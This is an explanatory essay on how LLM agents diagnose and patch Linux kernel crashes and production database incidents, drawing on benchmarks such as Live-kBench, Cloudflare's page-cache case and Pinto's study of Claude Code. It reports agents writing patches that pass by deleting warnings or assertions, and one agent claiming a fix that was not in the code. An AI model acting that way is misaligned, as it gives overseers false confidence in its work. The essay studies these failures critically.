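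The procedure was expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cost an average of $21.62 per bug across the 117 bugs, and each bug could take up to 16 rounds of building and testing.

Mathai and colleagues then compared 79 of the crash-stopping patches with the developers' fixes by hand. They judged 26 equivalent and 12 helpful because those addressed the right cause in a different way. The other 41, more than half, stopped the crash by changing or removing something the kernel was supposed to do, including one that dealt with a warning by deleting the line that printed it.

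### Crashes that stop and patches that match

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduced Live-kBench, the largest comparison of this kind. Live-kBench adds new syzbot bugs as they appear, and its first edition has 534, reported between April 2024 and December 2025. The agent is mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down, command-line version of SWE-agent. One of its commands, `run_kernel`, builds the patched kernel and runs the reproducer. The final test runs the reproducer 25 times, because many of the crashes are intermittent.

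With a limit of $5.60 per bug, three models from late 2025 scored as follows:

| Model | Crashes stopped | Patches equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 396 of the 534 crashes (about three quarters), but its patch also matched the developers' fix for only 106 (about a fifth). The other 290 patches stopped the crash in some other way, so stopping the crash is not enough to show that the model repaired the bug.

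Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. It was also given the message explaining the fix, and it voted nine times on each patch. A patch counted as equivalent if it got at least five votes. Its structure and logic had to match the fix, apart from details such as variable names. Huang and colleagues checked the judge against the earlier manual comparisons, and it agreed with people on 71 of 79 patches. It rejected five that people had considered equivalent and accepted three that they hadn't. These errors are too small to explain a gap between 20% and 74%.

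More attempts helped, but didn't close the gap between stopping the crash and producing an equivalent patch. When Gemini 3 Pro tried each bug ten times without a spending limit, it produced at least one patch that stopped the crash for 90% of the bugs, and at least one equivalent patch for 29%. A user would also have to pick out the right patch from those that stop the crash, which isn't possible using the reproducer alone.

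### A port number that turned negative

One of Code Researcher's patches shows how a symptom patch can pass the test. The bug was in QRTR, part of the kernel's networking code. Programs that use QRTR ask for a port, a number that identifies where messages should go. Port numbers can go up to 4,294,967,295, but the code stored them in a type of variable that holds nothing above 2,147,483,647, so larger numbers became negative. When the code passed a negative number to a function that reserves numbers, the function printed a warning.

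Code Researcher added checks that reject any port below zero. This stopped the warning because negative numbers no longer reached the function that raised it. But the patched kernel also rejects QRTR's widely used control port, because its number, 4,294,967,294, is stored as −2 in the variable. The developers instead switched to a version of the function that accepts large port numbers.

The table shows what happens when a program with administrator rights asks for different ports:

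| Port requested | Value in the variable | Original code | Code Researcher's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | works | works | works |
| 3,000,000,000 | −1,294,967,296 | warning | rejected | works |
| 4,294,967,294 (control port) | −2 | works | rejected | works |

The patch therefore broke a port that had worked, but the test could pass without it. The agent treated the negative number as bad input from the user. It would have found the defect by asking how a port number could be negative.

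Huang and colleagues found similar patches among those that stopped a crash but differed from the developers' fix. Some returned early to avoid the failing check. Others replaced a bad value with a valid one when the code should have reported an error. A third group removed the crash but left related data or error handling inconsistent.

### What running the kernel added

To measure the effect of testing, Huang and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro three times with `run_kernel` and three times without it, with no spending limit.

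| | Without `run_kernel` | With `run_kernel` |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes stopped | 58.1% | 75.0% |
| Patches equivalent to the developers' fix | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| Overlap between the files changed by the agent and by the developers | 64.9% | 64.4% |

On 534 bugs, this comes to about 90 more crashes stopped and one more patch equivalent to the developers' fix. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra patches only suppress the crash. These figures alone don't prove it, since some of the 90 could be correct repairs that differ from the developers' fix. But if testing had led the agent to better diagnoses, more of its patches should have matched the developers' fixes.

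The kind of feedback the command gives probably explains much of this result. The command reports whether the patch compiles and whether the kernel still crashes, and it includes the new stack trace if it does. It doesn't report variable values or the order of events before the crash, so an agent can learn that its patch stops the crash without learning whether its explanation is right. Gemini 3 Pro used the command only 1.8 times per attempt on average. Torvalds and his AI needed 18 boots for the Xe bug, but they used them to find the cause as well as to test a fix.

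Waiting also discourages experiments. Each use of the command took about 19 minutes and cost an estimated 28 cents. In an average attempt, the agent waited 33 minutes for the kernel to build and run, and less than 5 minutes for the model.

A lack of information about which files to change was not the main obstacle either. When Huang and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which files the developers had changed, the share of equivalent patches rose only from 15.3% to 17.2%. The share of crashes stopped fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, which they attribute to less suppression. Using the full version of SWE-agent or another agent program, OpenHands, also made little difference.

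The feedback could also be wrong, because `run_kernel` runs the reproducer only 5 times to save time. Huang and colleagues tested 5,340 finished patches, and 285 of them survived the first 5 runs but crashed in the next 20. They estimate that another 25 runs would lower the share of stopped crashes by two or three percentage points at most.

### Bugs fixed before and after the knowledge cutoff

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a published knowledge cutoff of January 2025, after which their knowledge becomes less reliable. Huang and colleagues compared the 218 bugs fixed by the end of that month with the 316 fixed later. The division isn't clean, because training data can include later material. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, so it may have seen some of the later fixes.

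| | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: crashes stopped, average attempt | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: equivalent patches, average attempt | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: at least one equivalent patch in ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: crashes stopped, average attempt | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: equivalent patches, average attempt | 13.3% | 11.3% |

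The paper's headline figure, that agents do up to 25% better on older bugs, is the relative difference between 26.3% and 33.0%. If the cutoff made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time with this many bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern, but on the same bugs, so its results add little independent evidence.

Memorized fixes are a reasonable explanation for the better results on older bugs, but those bugs might also have been easier. Huang and colleagues found no large differences between older and newer bugs in the size of the fixes or the parts of the kernel involved. KernelDiag, however, did better on newer crashes. Memorization may therefore add a few percentage points to the Live-kBench scores, which is small compared with the gap between how often agents stop a crash and how often they match the fix.

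It could matter more for the earlier agents. The fixes for all 279 kGym bugs had been public since 2023 or earlier, so those scores can't be used to compare old bugs with new ones. Mathai and colleagues tried CrashFixer on recent bugs that nobody had fixed yet, and they describe two good patches, including the one for the memory region. But unrelated kernel crashes disrupted the automatic scoring, so there is no success rate.

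### Correct patches that differ from the fix

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, so the share of equivalent patches understates how often agents succeed. For example, CrashFixer's other good patch for an open bug was for a Wacom drawing tablet driver that tried to reserve a buffer for zero-length packets. The developers proposed checking the length just after the driver calculated it, while CrashFixer checked it in the function that reserves the buffer. In both versions, the driver stops setting up the device and returns an error, although the error codes differ. Mathai and colleagues considered the patch as good as the developers' version, but the strict judge in Live-kBench might have rejected it.

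Huang and colleagues accept this objection. They say the true share of valid patches lies between the share that match and the share that stop the crash. For Claude Opus 4.5, that range is 20% to 74%. The upper limit is also uncertain, because some patches fixed the original bug but were counted as failures when the reproducer triggered another bug already in the kernel.

The 79 patches that people compared by hand allow a rough estimate within this range. Of the 53 that weren't equivalent, 12 addressed the right cause. If the same proportion held for Claude's 290 crash-stopping patches that weren't equivalent, about 66 would too. Adding the 106 equivalent patches gives 172 of 534, or about a third. The estimate could be too low, because it assumes that Claude's non-equivalent patches are no better than those of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could also be too high, because a patch that addresses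 the right cause can still be faulty. One of the 12 correctly checked for a negative size in a file system's symbolic links but left out a step from the developers' fix.

None of these papers tests patched kernels thoroughly enough to settle the question. Bai and colleagues point out that a wrong kernel patch can silently corrupt data or make processes wait for each other forever, without failing any test. Review by the kernel's maintainers is stricter, since they can reject a patch that removes a crash without addressing its cause. Human patches don't always pass at the first attempt either. Bai and Zhang recovered the discussions of roughly 5,000 bugs, and for 1,099 of them developers had posted more than one version of a patch. About a quarter of those involved correctness problems, and about a sixth involved incomplete fixes.

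Syzbot now puts AI patches through this review. In February, Vyukov (2026) announced in *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server* that syzbot had begun using agents that can build kernels, run reproducers and write patches. A human reviewer comments on each patch, can ask the agent to revise it, and must sign it before it goes to the public mailing lists. By early August, according to Nogikh, maintainers had merged nine of these patches and approved four more. Nogikh doesn't say how many patches the agent wrote, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated, and the reviewers' comments may have improved the patches that maintainers accepted. Vyukov also plans to give the agents a debugger and tracing tools, so they can examine what happened before a crash as well as check whether a patch stops it.

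## A page-cache crash at Cloudflare and the patch that hid it

Every agent in those kernel experiments had a reproducer, but a crash on a working server may leave only a crash dump. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, runs Linux in more than 330 cities. In early 2026, some of its servers kept crashing at the same line of the kernel. Its Linux team had an agent analyse a crash dump and then sent a patch to the kernel's mailing list, where kernel developers questioned it. The messages there don't mention AI, but *Automating Linux Kernel Crash Analysis with LLMs* (Arges, 2026), the slides of a talk that a member of the team gave in May, describes the agent's role.

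### The page before the right one

The kernel keeps file contents in memory, in the page cache, so that programs don't have to wait for the disk every time. It divides a file into numbered pages, usually of 4 KiB, and can handle neighbouring pages together as one block, called a folio. A folio may have one page or hundreds. Large folios need less bookkeeping but can waste memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Transparent Hugepage Support* gives the example of a program that touches a single byte and ties up 2 MB instead of 4 KB. When the kernel needs to remove only part of a large folio, it can split the folio into smaller ones.

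The kernel keeps an index for each file that records which folio holds each page. A program can map a file into its memory and read the file by reading that memory. If the page it needs isn't available to it yet, the kernel looks up the page's number in the index and locks the folio it finds. The kernel then checks that the folio still belongs to the file. If it doesn't, for example because the file has just been shortened, the kernel repeats the lookup. Otherwise, it asserts that the folio contains the requested page, and this assertion failed at Cloudflare.

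The program involved was usually `journalctl`, which displays system logs. Arges (2026) posted one of the crash reports in *fix for large folio split race in page cache*. The register values in that report indicate that `journalctl` was trying to access page 29,563 of a log file, but the kernel had fetched a folio starting at page 29,562. Since that folio didn't contain page 29,563, it must have been exactly one page long, so the kernel had fetched the page just before the right one.

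The agent examined registers, data structures and memory contents in the crash dump. It concluded that there was a race between one processor looking up a folio and another splitting it. This was a good lead, since a split is an obvious way for a folio to stop containing a page. But the agent didn't explain how the two operations could conflict.

### Trying again instead of crashing

The patch, in Arges's *mm/filemap* (2026), handles the second check like the first. It removes the assertion from three places, so if the folio doesn't contain the page, the kernel releases it instead of crashing. In two of those places the kernel then repeats the lookup, and in the third it moves on.

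In the message, Arges asked for comments and said only that a race with splitting "seems plausible" from reading the code. In the covering letter, Arges called the patch a mitigation, said the team had failed to build a self-contained reproducer, and asked whether there was a better approach.

Less than an hour later, Matthew Wilcox, who designed folios, replied in *mm/filemap* (2026) that existing code was supposed to prevent this. He explained that each folio has a counter for its current users. Before a split, the kernel sets this counter to zero, which kernel developers call freezing the folio. Freezing fails if anything else is using the folio, and nothing can start using a frozen one. However, a reader can find a folio in the index, and another processor can carry out the whole split before the reader starts using it. The folio may then no longer contain the right page, so the reader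 checks the index again after registering as a user and starts over if the entry has changed.

Wilcox wrote that if the patch worked, "we need to understand why it works". He asked how a reader had got past the second check of the index with the wrong folio.

Kiryl Shutsemau, another kernel developer, tried to find a hole in this argument. Shutsemau (2026), in the same thread, asked whether the second look might return the old folio and so notice nothing. Wilcox answered with an example. Suppose a reader wants page 1,499 and finds a folio of 512 pages that starts at page 1,024. Another processor then splits it into two halves of 256 pages:

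| | Pages |
|---|---|
| Folio before the split | 1,024 to 1,535 |
| First half, which the reader is still holding | 1,024 to 1,279 |
| Second half, which contains page 1,499 | 1,280 to 1,535 |

When the reader checks the index a second time, it should find the second half of the split folio. That isn't the folio it is holding, so it starts over. Wilcox worked through another kind of split and got the same result. He wrote that the argument holds "unless folio splitting is buggy", and ended by asking whether he had missed something, perhaps a problem with the order in which processors see each other's writes to memory.

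This is the kind of reasoning Naur had in mind. Wilcox saw, without running anything, that the proposed explanation was incomplete, because he knew what the code was meant to guarantee. His exception turned out to describe a real bug that another developer had already found.

In a message that Wilcox quotes, Shutsemau wrote more bluntly that the patch "doesn't fix anything, but hides the problem". Shutsemau preferred to turn the assertion into a warning and then retry. Wilcox saw a danger in any retry, because if the index were permanently damaged, every new lookup would return the same wrong folio and the kernel would retry forever.

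### Twelve days without a crash

The failure happened often enough to study without a reproducer. Arges reported about one crash a day in a sample of roughly 128 machines, and was reluctant to install a patch that might make the machines hang instead of crash. Shutsemau replied that it would be useful to know whether the condition persisted or went away on a retry, and Arges agreed to find out.

On 23 March, Arges reported that a set of machines had been running the patch since 11 March. The patch seemed to address the issue, and a search for lockups related to files or folios had found none. Arges offered to resubmit the patch, this time as a finished proposal.

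The patch removed the assertion that produced the crashes, so their absence doesn't show whether the underlying cause was fixed. This crash couldn't have happened even if the kernel had kept fetching the wrong folio. The rounding in the Xe driver likewise kept the check for misaligned addresses from triggering. Many of the patches that stopped crashes in the kernel benchmarks may also have passed only the weakest test, which is whether the crashes stop.

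The absence of lockups is more informative, provided that the kernel did fetch some wrong folios during those 12 days. If there were as many patched machines as in the earlier sample and they failed at the same rate, there should have been about 12 wrong fetches, and the probability of none is e^−12, or about 1 in 160,000. In that case, the retries almost certainly succeeded, which rules out permanent damage to those entries in the index. With a tenth as many machines, the expected number is 1.2, and the probability of none is 30%. Arges's message doesn't give the number of machines.

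Shutsemau's version would have removed this uncertainty while keeping the servers running. It would have logged a warning before each retry, recording when the kernel fetched a wrong folio, which folio it was, and whether the next lookup succeeded.

### One folio in two places

A fix for a bug in folio splitting was already on the mailing list when Cloudflare posted its patch. Zi Yan, a kernel developer at Nvidia, had sent the first version on 27 February and the second on 2 March, three days before Cloudflare's message. Bas van Dijk of DFINITY, a foundation that develops a blockchain network, had reported the bug and supplied a reproducer.

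In the reproducer described in *mm/huge_memory* (Yan, 2026), one process maps a file that exists only in memory and reads it continuously with 16 threads. Meanwhile, another process punches holes in the file, which forces the kernel to split large folios. Some of the readers then get data from the wrong page.

The bug is in a form of splitting that produces pieces of different sizes. The kernel halves a folio, then halves one of the halves, and continues until it has isolated the part it wants. Yan's example splits a folio f into four pieces, which he calls f, f2, f3 and f4. The first piece keeps the name of the original. The table, adapted from his diagram, shows what the index lists for each part of the file:

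| | First part | Second part | Third part | Fourth part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | f | f2 | f3 | f4 |
| During the split, before Yan's fix | f | f2 | f3 | **f3** |
| During the split, after Yan's fix | f | f | f | f |

At this point all four pieces are frozen, so the wrong entry does no harm yet. The kernel then goes through the new pieces one at a time, unfreezing each and writing it into the index:

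1. It unfreezes f2 and writes f2 into the second place.
2. It unfreezes f3 and writes f3 into the third place.
3. It unfreezes f4 and writes f4 into the fourth place, replacing the wrong entry.
4. It unfreezes f.

Between steps 2 and 3, the fourth place in the index still contains f3, but f3 is no longer frozen. A reader looking up the fourth part can find f3 and start using it. The safeguard that Wilcox described, which checks the index a second time, doesn't prevent this because it only detects an entry that has changed between the two checks, and here the entry is wrongly f3 both times.

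Yan's fix leaves the original folio f in all four places until the kernel has written the correct entries. f stays frozen until the end, so a reader that finds it too early can't use it and must retry. The merged version adds nine lines and removes four.

The evidence for this fix is much stronger than for the retry. Yan's *mm/huge_memory* collects the discussion of the fix's first version, in which the developer Lance Yang reports testing it with a new C reproducer. Data became corrupt in fewer than 10 runs without the fix, while 1,000 runs with it were clean, which puts the remaining failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The test also checked the data that readers received, so removing an assertion could not have made it pass. The explanation for the bug also accounts for details that a general suspicion of a race does not, such as why the older way of splitting a folio into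 equal pieces is unaffected.

Knowing the code seems to have mattered here too. Yan had written the function that leaves the duplicate entry, and he invited his colleagues to blame him for not having gone into all the details at the time. Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviewed the fix, had to ask why unfreezing the new folios caused a problem, and his guess about what the index contained was slightly off. Yan corrected it and added that the bug occurs only when the split falls in the second half of the old folio.

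AI also helped with this fix, but only with the testing. Yan's *selftests/mm* turns DFINITY's reproducer into a permanent kernel test. Yan notes that the AI coding tool Cursor did the first conversion from Rust to C. The test writes each page's number into the page, so a reader can immediately detect a wrong page.

### Was it the same bug?

On 30 March, Shutsemau asked Arges whether Yan's fix was relevant and whether the crashing machines already had it. No one in the thread confirmed that the fix stopped Cloudflare's crashes. Arges wrote in his slides that "another fix" eventually addressed the crashes, but he didn't name it.

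Some of the evidence fits. The kernel in the published crash report has the date 15 January in its name, six weeks before Yan posted anything, so it can't have contained his fix. The wrong folio was right next to the correct one, as f3 is to f4. A wrong entry that disappears within moments would also explain why retries didn't hang the machines. However, a reader still holding the first half of a split two-page folio would have produced the same crash report if something else had kept the second check of the index from catching the mistake.

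The circumstances also differ. Arges suspected that a memory shortage was causing the splits, whereas Yan mentions truncation, which removes part of a file, as the operation that uses the faulty function. DFINITY's file existed only in memory, while Cloudflare's was on disk in an XFS file system. Knowing which operation split the folio under `journalctl` would have helped settle the question.

Arges's patch names the commit that converted the page-lookup code to folios as the source of the bug, while Yan's names the commit that introduced the new way of splitting folios. Kernel developers had already considered both kinds of explanation in September 2025, when they discussed an earlier syzbot report of the same failed assertion. In *kernel BUG in filemap_fault (2)*, Hildenbrand (2025) suggested that either a split had happened in the meantime or the page cache contained something wrong. Cloudflare's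 patch dealt with the first possibility, and Yan's bug is an example of the second.

The retry protected only the three places that had contained the assertion. If Yan's bug was the cause, other code could still have used a wrong folio without checking it and received wrong data without crashing, as DFINITY's readers did. The retry would also have removed the crashes that made the problem visible at Cloudflare.

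### Searching for the cause instead of the symptom

Cloudflare could have found Yan's patch before writing its own by searching for the race between lookup and split that the agent had already inferred. The agent's diagnosis was incomplete, but it was enough for this search because Yan titled the patch as a fix for a "folio_split() race condition". A search for the failed assertion would have missed the patch, because Yan describes corrupted data and never mentions the assertion.

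People missed the connection too. Yan's fix to the Linux kernel's *mm/huge_memory* lists Wilcox among the people to notify, but nobody in the Cloudflare thread mentioned the fix until Shutsemau did, 25 days after the first message.

Arges's slides describe a similar experience from an early trial, in which an agent found a real bug and wrote a patch almost identical to one that someone had just posted. The team now keeps a local copy of the kernel mailing lists for its agents to search. Searching by hand is slow because there are many lists and several versions of the kernel source, and people overlook things.

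### Two bugs that looked like one

The second case in the slides started with a report from the kernel's memory-error detector that code for printing function names had read outside its permitted memory. The team at first saw one bug, but the agent identified two.

The way Cloudflare sorts its crashes made the two easy to confuse. Its machines send about a million error events a month to a program that groups them by stack trace into about 80 issues. But different defects can produce similar traces. Cloudflare also runs many kernel versions at once, and the same defect can produce different traces on different versions.

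The agent did much of the tedious work, such as following pointers from one data structure to the next and drawing diagrams of the stack. The team also used automation to search the many reports for bad values in a variable called `modname`. These turned out to be related to BPF, a system for loading small programs into a running kernel. After that discovery, the team had a working reproducer. The fix was to add existing patches from newer kernels to the older version Cloudflare was using.

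One of the bugs may have been a fault that Roeck (2026) reported on 28 February in *6.18.14-rc2 review*. The variable `modname` should point to the name of a kernel module or be empty. A patch copied into the older kernel removed code that emptied it. The newest kernel didn't need that code because of another patch, which nobody had copied. When the older kernel then printed the name of a BPF function, it treated whatever was in `modname` as an address and crashed. Roeck doesn't mention Cloudflare, so the link is a guess based on the variable, the role of BPF and the remedy. Such a bug would be hard to find by reading only the patch that caused it, since that patch is correct in the kernel its developer wrote it for.

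### Confident statements and difficult reproducers

Arges warns that models can be "confidently wrong". The examples on the slide include "This is the smoking gun" and "Now I have the complete picture". The AI in Torvalds's session made the opposite mistake when it declared a solvable problem impossible. In both cases, the model sounded more certain than the evidence justified. Arges recommends treating every claim as a hypothesis until a test confirms it, and recording failed hypotheses so that the agent doesn't return to them. Switching models can also help when one gets stuck.

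Testing a claim usually requires a reproducer, and getting one was often the hardest part. A crash may need particular hardware, a shortage of memory, heavy network traffic or certain BPF programs. For the page-cache crash, the team had to modify the kernel to lengthen the time in which the race could occur. Such a change makes a rare failure easier to trigger but weakens the evidence, because the modified kernel may fail in a way that the original can't.

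The team tried two ways of using a model. In the first, an agent operated the crash-dump debugger itself and wrote down what it learned as reusable instructions. It could explore freely, but it didn't reproduce bugs or test its patches. In the second, an ordinary Python program was in charge and called the model for individual steps:

1. Analyse the crash and form a hypothesis.
2. Write a program that should trigger the crash, and run it.
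3. Use a tracer to check whether the program reached the suspected code.
4. If it didn't, revise the program and try again.

Without the tracer, the team might have accepted a crash from a different bug, as happened with Zeller's looser test for TROFF. A tracer also makes failed attempts useful by showing whether the program reached the suspected code. If it didn't, the attempt did not test the hypothesis. This method gave systematic results, but it was slow, sometimes got stuck and needed more human guidance.

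The current workflow combines the two. The abstract of Arges's talk describes an agent that does the initial analysis of a crash autonomously, but in the workflow on the slides, people still guide the work from one stage to the next. The written instructions also need upkeep because they go out of date when the kernel changes, and longer instructions take up more of the context window.

According to Arges, the agents helped most with crash-dump analysis, following pointers, recognising duplicate reports and searching for existing fixes. In these tasks the evidence already exists, but there is a lot of it to go through. The slides give no success rates or hours saved, so this ranking is the impression of the team that built the tools. It does fit both cases, in which the agent got useful facts out of the crash dumps, but people who knew the code had to work out how a reader could get past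 the kernel's safeguards.

Other kernel developers report some of the same obstacles. *From Findings to Fixes* (Tan, 2026), the description of an October talk about triaging more than 1,000 kernel bugs, lists missing reproducers and duplicates among the reasons AI-assisted findings need checking. Cloudflare wants to fully automate the sorting of new crashes. It plans to let the system propose patches only once the team is confident in it, and with a person involved.

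## Eight database incidents diagnosed by an agent in production

An agent could study Cloudflare's crash dumps for as long as it needed, but database failures often leave much less evidence because the state that caused them may last only a moment. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows the coding agent Claude Code through eight database incidents at an unnamed technology company whose system sends WhatsApp messages, texts and emails for marketing campaigns. Pinto concluded that the agent's diagnoses were limited mostly by its access to evidence rather than by its reasoning.

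Six of the eight incidents involved locks or transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database carries out completely or not at all. While a transaction changes a row, it holds a lock on that row, so other transactions have to wait to change it. In a deadlock, two transactions each hold a lock that the other needs, so neither can continue until the database cancels one. One incident was a race in which part of the messaging system read a batch of rows, a clean-up process deleted some of them, and the system failed when it tried to update the deleted rows. Such failures appear only when many processes run at once, so a developer can rarely reproduce them on one machine.

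### How Pinto studied the incidents

The incidents happened within ten days. The study covers 27 sessions, in which the agent made about 3,000 tool calls, mostly shell commands. Pinto read the transcripts, including the agent's private reasoning, and checked them against the commit history, which records each fix and correction. Pinto counted a hypothesis or fix as a false start if the agent later withdrew it or a later commit corrected it.

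Pinto was also the engineer who directed the agent during the incidents, and the only person who classified its mistakes. Claude Code helped analyse the transcripts and draft the paper. The raw data is confidential, so outsiders can't check the classification.

The agent program was Claude Code, but about 79% of the calls went to a cheaper open-weight model from DeepSeek, which the company encouraged its engineers to use. Claude Opus handled about 17%. Pinto didn't record which model proposed which hypothesis.

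On a developer's machine, the agent could read all 406,000 lines of code and run the tests. In production, it could search some of the logs, but others required a login it didn't have. It could write database queries, but a person had to run them, and by then a lock might have been released.

| Incident | Depended on concurrency | Fix commits | Deployments | Did the first attempt hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
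| Servers ran out of memory | no | 2 | 2 | It stopped only the symptom |
| A step waited for its own lock | yes | 3 | 3 | no |
| A lock was not released | yes | 6 | 3 | no |
| The message queue was saved too early | no | 2 | 2 | yes |
| A campaign vanished from the operator's screen | no | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Messages went out too slowly | yes | 0 | 0 | no |
| A process deleted rows that another was about to update | yes | 5 | 2 | no |
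| A retry after a deadlock lost work | yes | 3 | 1 | no |

The agent made a false start on all five incidents that depended on concurrency (several processes running at once), but on none of the other three.

### Six wrong explanations for slow sending

The agent investigated the slow sending over several sessions, from the third day to the ninth. It proposed six causes, and all of them turned out to be wrong:

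| Suspected cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The checks before each message | They took 0.34 seconds per 100 rows |
| The scheduler's interval | Raising it did not speed up sending |
| The limit of three batches per pass | The system was sending only two |
| Sending lines that were not eligible | Campaigns were finishing, with 11,476 messages sent and none waiting |
| A cap on message volume | No active campaign had one |
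| The waiting time before the system picked up abandoned work | Shortening it did not help |

The bottleneck was a recurring step called the retry sweep, which handled at most five campaign runs at a time. That was too few when many campaigns were emptying their queues at once. The team raised the limit to eight by changing one line of configuration.

Most of these hypotheses were reasonable, and the agent dropped each one when the evidence went against it. But the limit of five had been in the repository's deployment settings from the start. If the agent had begun by listing every setting that could slow down sending, the list would have included the retry sweep. The settings couldn't show that the system was reaching this limit, which is why Pinto also blames the lack of live measurements.

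### A retry that threw away work

On the tenth day, the agent investigated deadlocks in a PostgreSQL database. When a deadlock occurs, PostgreSQL reports which process is waiting for which lock. The application's logging code cut this report short, so the agent could see that one process was waiting but not which process was blocking it. The database server's log had the full report, but the agent couldn't read it.

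Without the cause, the agent wrote code to survive the deadlock by trying again. This code introduced a new bug:

1. A trigger adds a campaign's messages to the queue but doesn't yet save them permanently.
2. In the same transaction, the next step starts choosing which customers will receive a message.
3. A deadlock interrupts this step.
4. The new code calls `rollback()`, which cancels the whole transaction, including the messages added to the queue.
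5. The second attempt tries to read data that the rollback has invalidated, and fails.

The agent had written in a comment that the rollback "discards only the orchestration state", meaning the work of choosing customers. The eventual fix used a savepoint, a marker inside a transaction that lets the program undo later work without losing what came before it.

An earlier correct fix probably made this bug possible. On the fifth day, the team had stopped saving the queue early because a failure after an early save could make the system send a message twice. After that change, the queue was still unsaved when the next step ran, so a rollback could erase it.

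Pinto writes that the agent reached the right diagnosis every time, which is too generous in this case. The agent found the defect in its own retry but never identified which transactions had caused the deadlock. Retrying after a deadlock is normal practice, but it leaves the root cause in place. The team also left the cause of the memory failures in place. The agent had found that the program loaded a campaign's entire audience into memory at once, but the team gave the servers more memory instead of changing this.

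### The price of a wrong guess

A second developer had to approve each change, and the delivery pipeline then took about 12 minutes to test and release it. After that, the team had to wait to see whether the failure came back. For the step that waited for its own lock, the agent had to write and deploy a probe just to see the current locks. Meanwhile, other people's messages were waiting in the queue, which is not a concern when an agent tests a kernel in a virtual machine.

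The numbers don't support Pinto's claim that each wrong guess led to a deployment. The agent made six wrong guesses about the slow sending, and the table lists no deployments for that incident. The five incidents that depended on concurrency averaged 1.8 deployments and 3.4 fix commits, while the other three averaged 1.7 of each. The wrong guesses therefore seem to have caused extra rewriting, but few extra deployments.

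Wrong diagnoses were also followed by extra work in *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of failures in cloud services. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 attempts to stop a failure after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Some of this difference may arise because harder problems lead to both wrong diagnoses and more attempts.

### False starts and fabrications

Pinto separates false starts from fabrications because they need different remedies. More evidence should help with a false start, which fits everything the agent has seen so far. A fabrication contradicts evidence the agent already has, so the model needs to stay closer to that evidence. Pinto found no fabrications in the eight incidents. The closest case came three days earlier, when the agent reported making a fix that was not in the code and later noticed the error itself.

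This definition is lenient because it counts only what the agent has already read. If a careless search misses the relevant file, the agent's resulting errors count as false starts instead of fabrications. The comment about the rollback is also a borderline case. The same set of changes had just fixed an identical error elsewhere in the program, so the agent may already have seen what a rollback does to loaded data.

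### Was access the main limit?

For each of the five incidents that depended on concurrency, Pinto listed what the agent couldn't see and what it got wrong:

| Incident | Evidence out of reach | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| A step waited for its own lock | Current locks | none |
| A lock was not released | Current locks | The first guess contradicted the code |
| Messages went out too slowly | Live measurements of sending | Did not check the limit in the settings |
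| A process deleted rows that another was about to update | Clear information about which environment it was in | Fixed on a real but old problem |
| A retry after a deadlock lost work | The full deadlock report | Misunderstood what a rollback does |

Lack of access alone limited the agent in one incident, and access and reasoning together limited it in four. Reasoning alone was never the limit. Access was therefore a problem in five incidents and reasoning in four, so the claim that access matters more rests on a difference of one incident.

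That incident count also depends on how Pinto classified the deleted-rows incident. The agent started investigating in a test environment, noticed the mistake and switched to production. It could have checked the environment at the start, so this could be called a reasoning error too, which would make reasoning the only limit in that incident. The agent also had the most help with access in that incident, where people ran 25 of its 28 production queries.

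Gaps in access are also easier to find than errors in reasoning, because some further measurement would have helped in almost any production failure. Pinto acknowledges that a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors, and that the study can't show that missing access caused the false starts because it had no controlled comparison.

In a small controlled comparison, Yan, Dai and colleagues (*CTBench*, 2026) gave four agents 19 telecom network faults to diagnose, once with only indirect evidence and once with a command that showed the fault directly. They kept the model the same.

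| Agent | Correct with indirect evidence | Correct with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37% | 74% |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16% | 47% |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7-Max | 37% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 74% |

Better access helped three of the agents a lot. Claude Code, however, did as well with indirect evidence as Codex did with direct evidence, so good reasoning may sometimes make up for poor access. With 19 tasks and one attempt at each, Claude Code's result could be luck, especially as it did worse than Codex on the full set of 126 faults. Yan and colleagues examined failed attempts by two of the agents and found that the agents had often seen useful evidence but still drawn the wrong conclusion.

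Agents also struggle when they have nearly all the access that Pinto's agent lacked. In *DiagDBench*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave agents administrator rights on live databases with planted faults. The best agent, using GPT-6 Astra, scored 56 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash scored 43 with the same tools and instructions. The score combines how well the agent restored the database's speed with the quality of its report, so it isn't the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly. The test cases were unusually hard because the researchers had picked those on which an older agent did worst.

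In one of these cases, GPT-6 Astra saw which sessions were blocking others and closed them. New sessions kept replacing them, and the agent kept closing those too. Although it had full access to the database, it never traced the program creating the sessions, so it treated the symptom rather than the cause.

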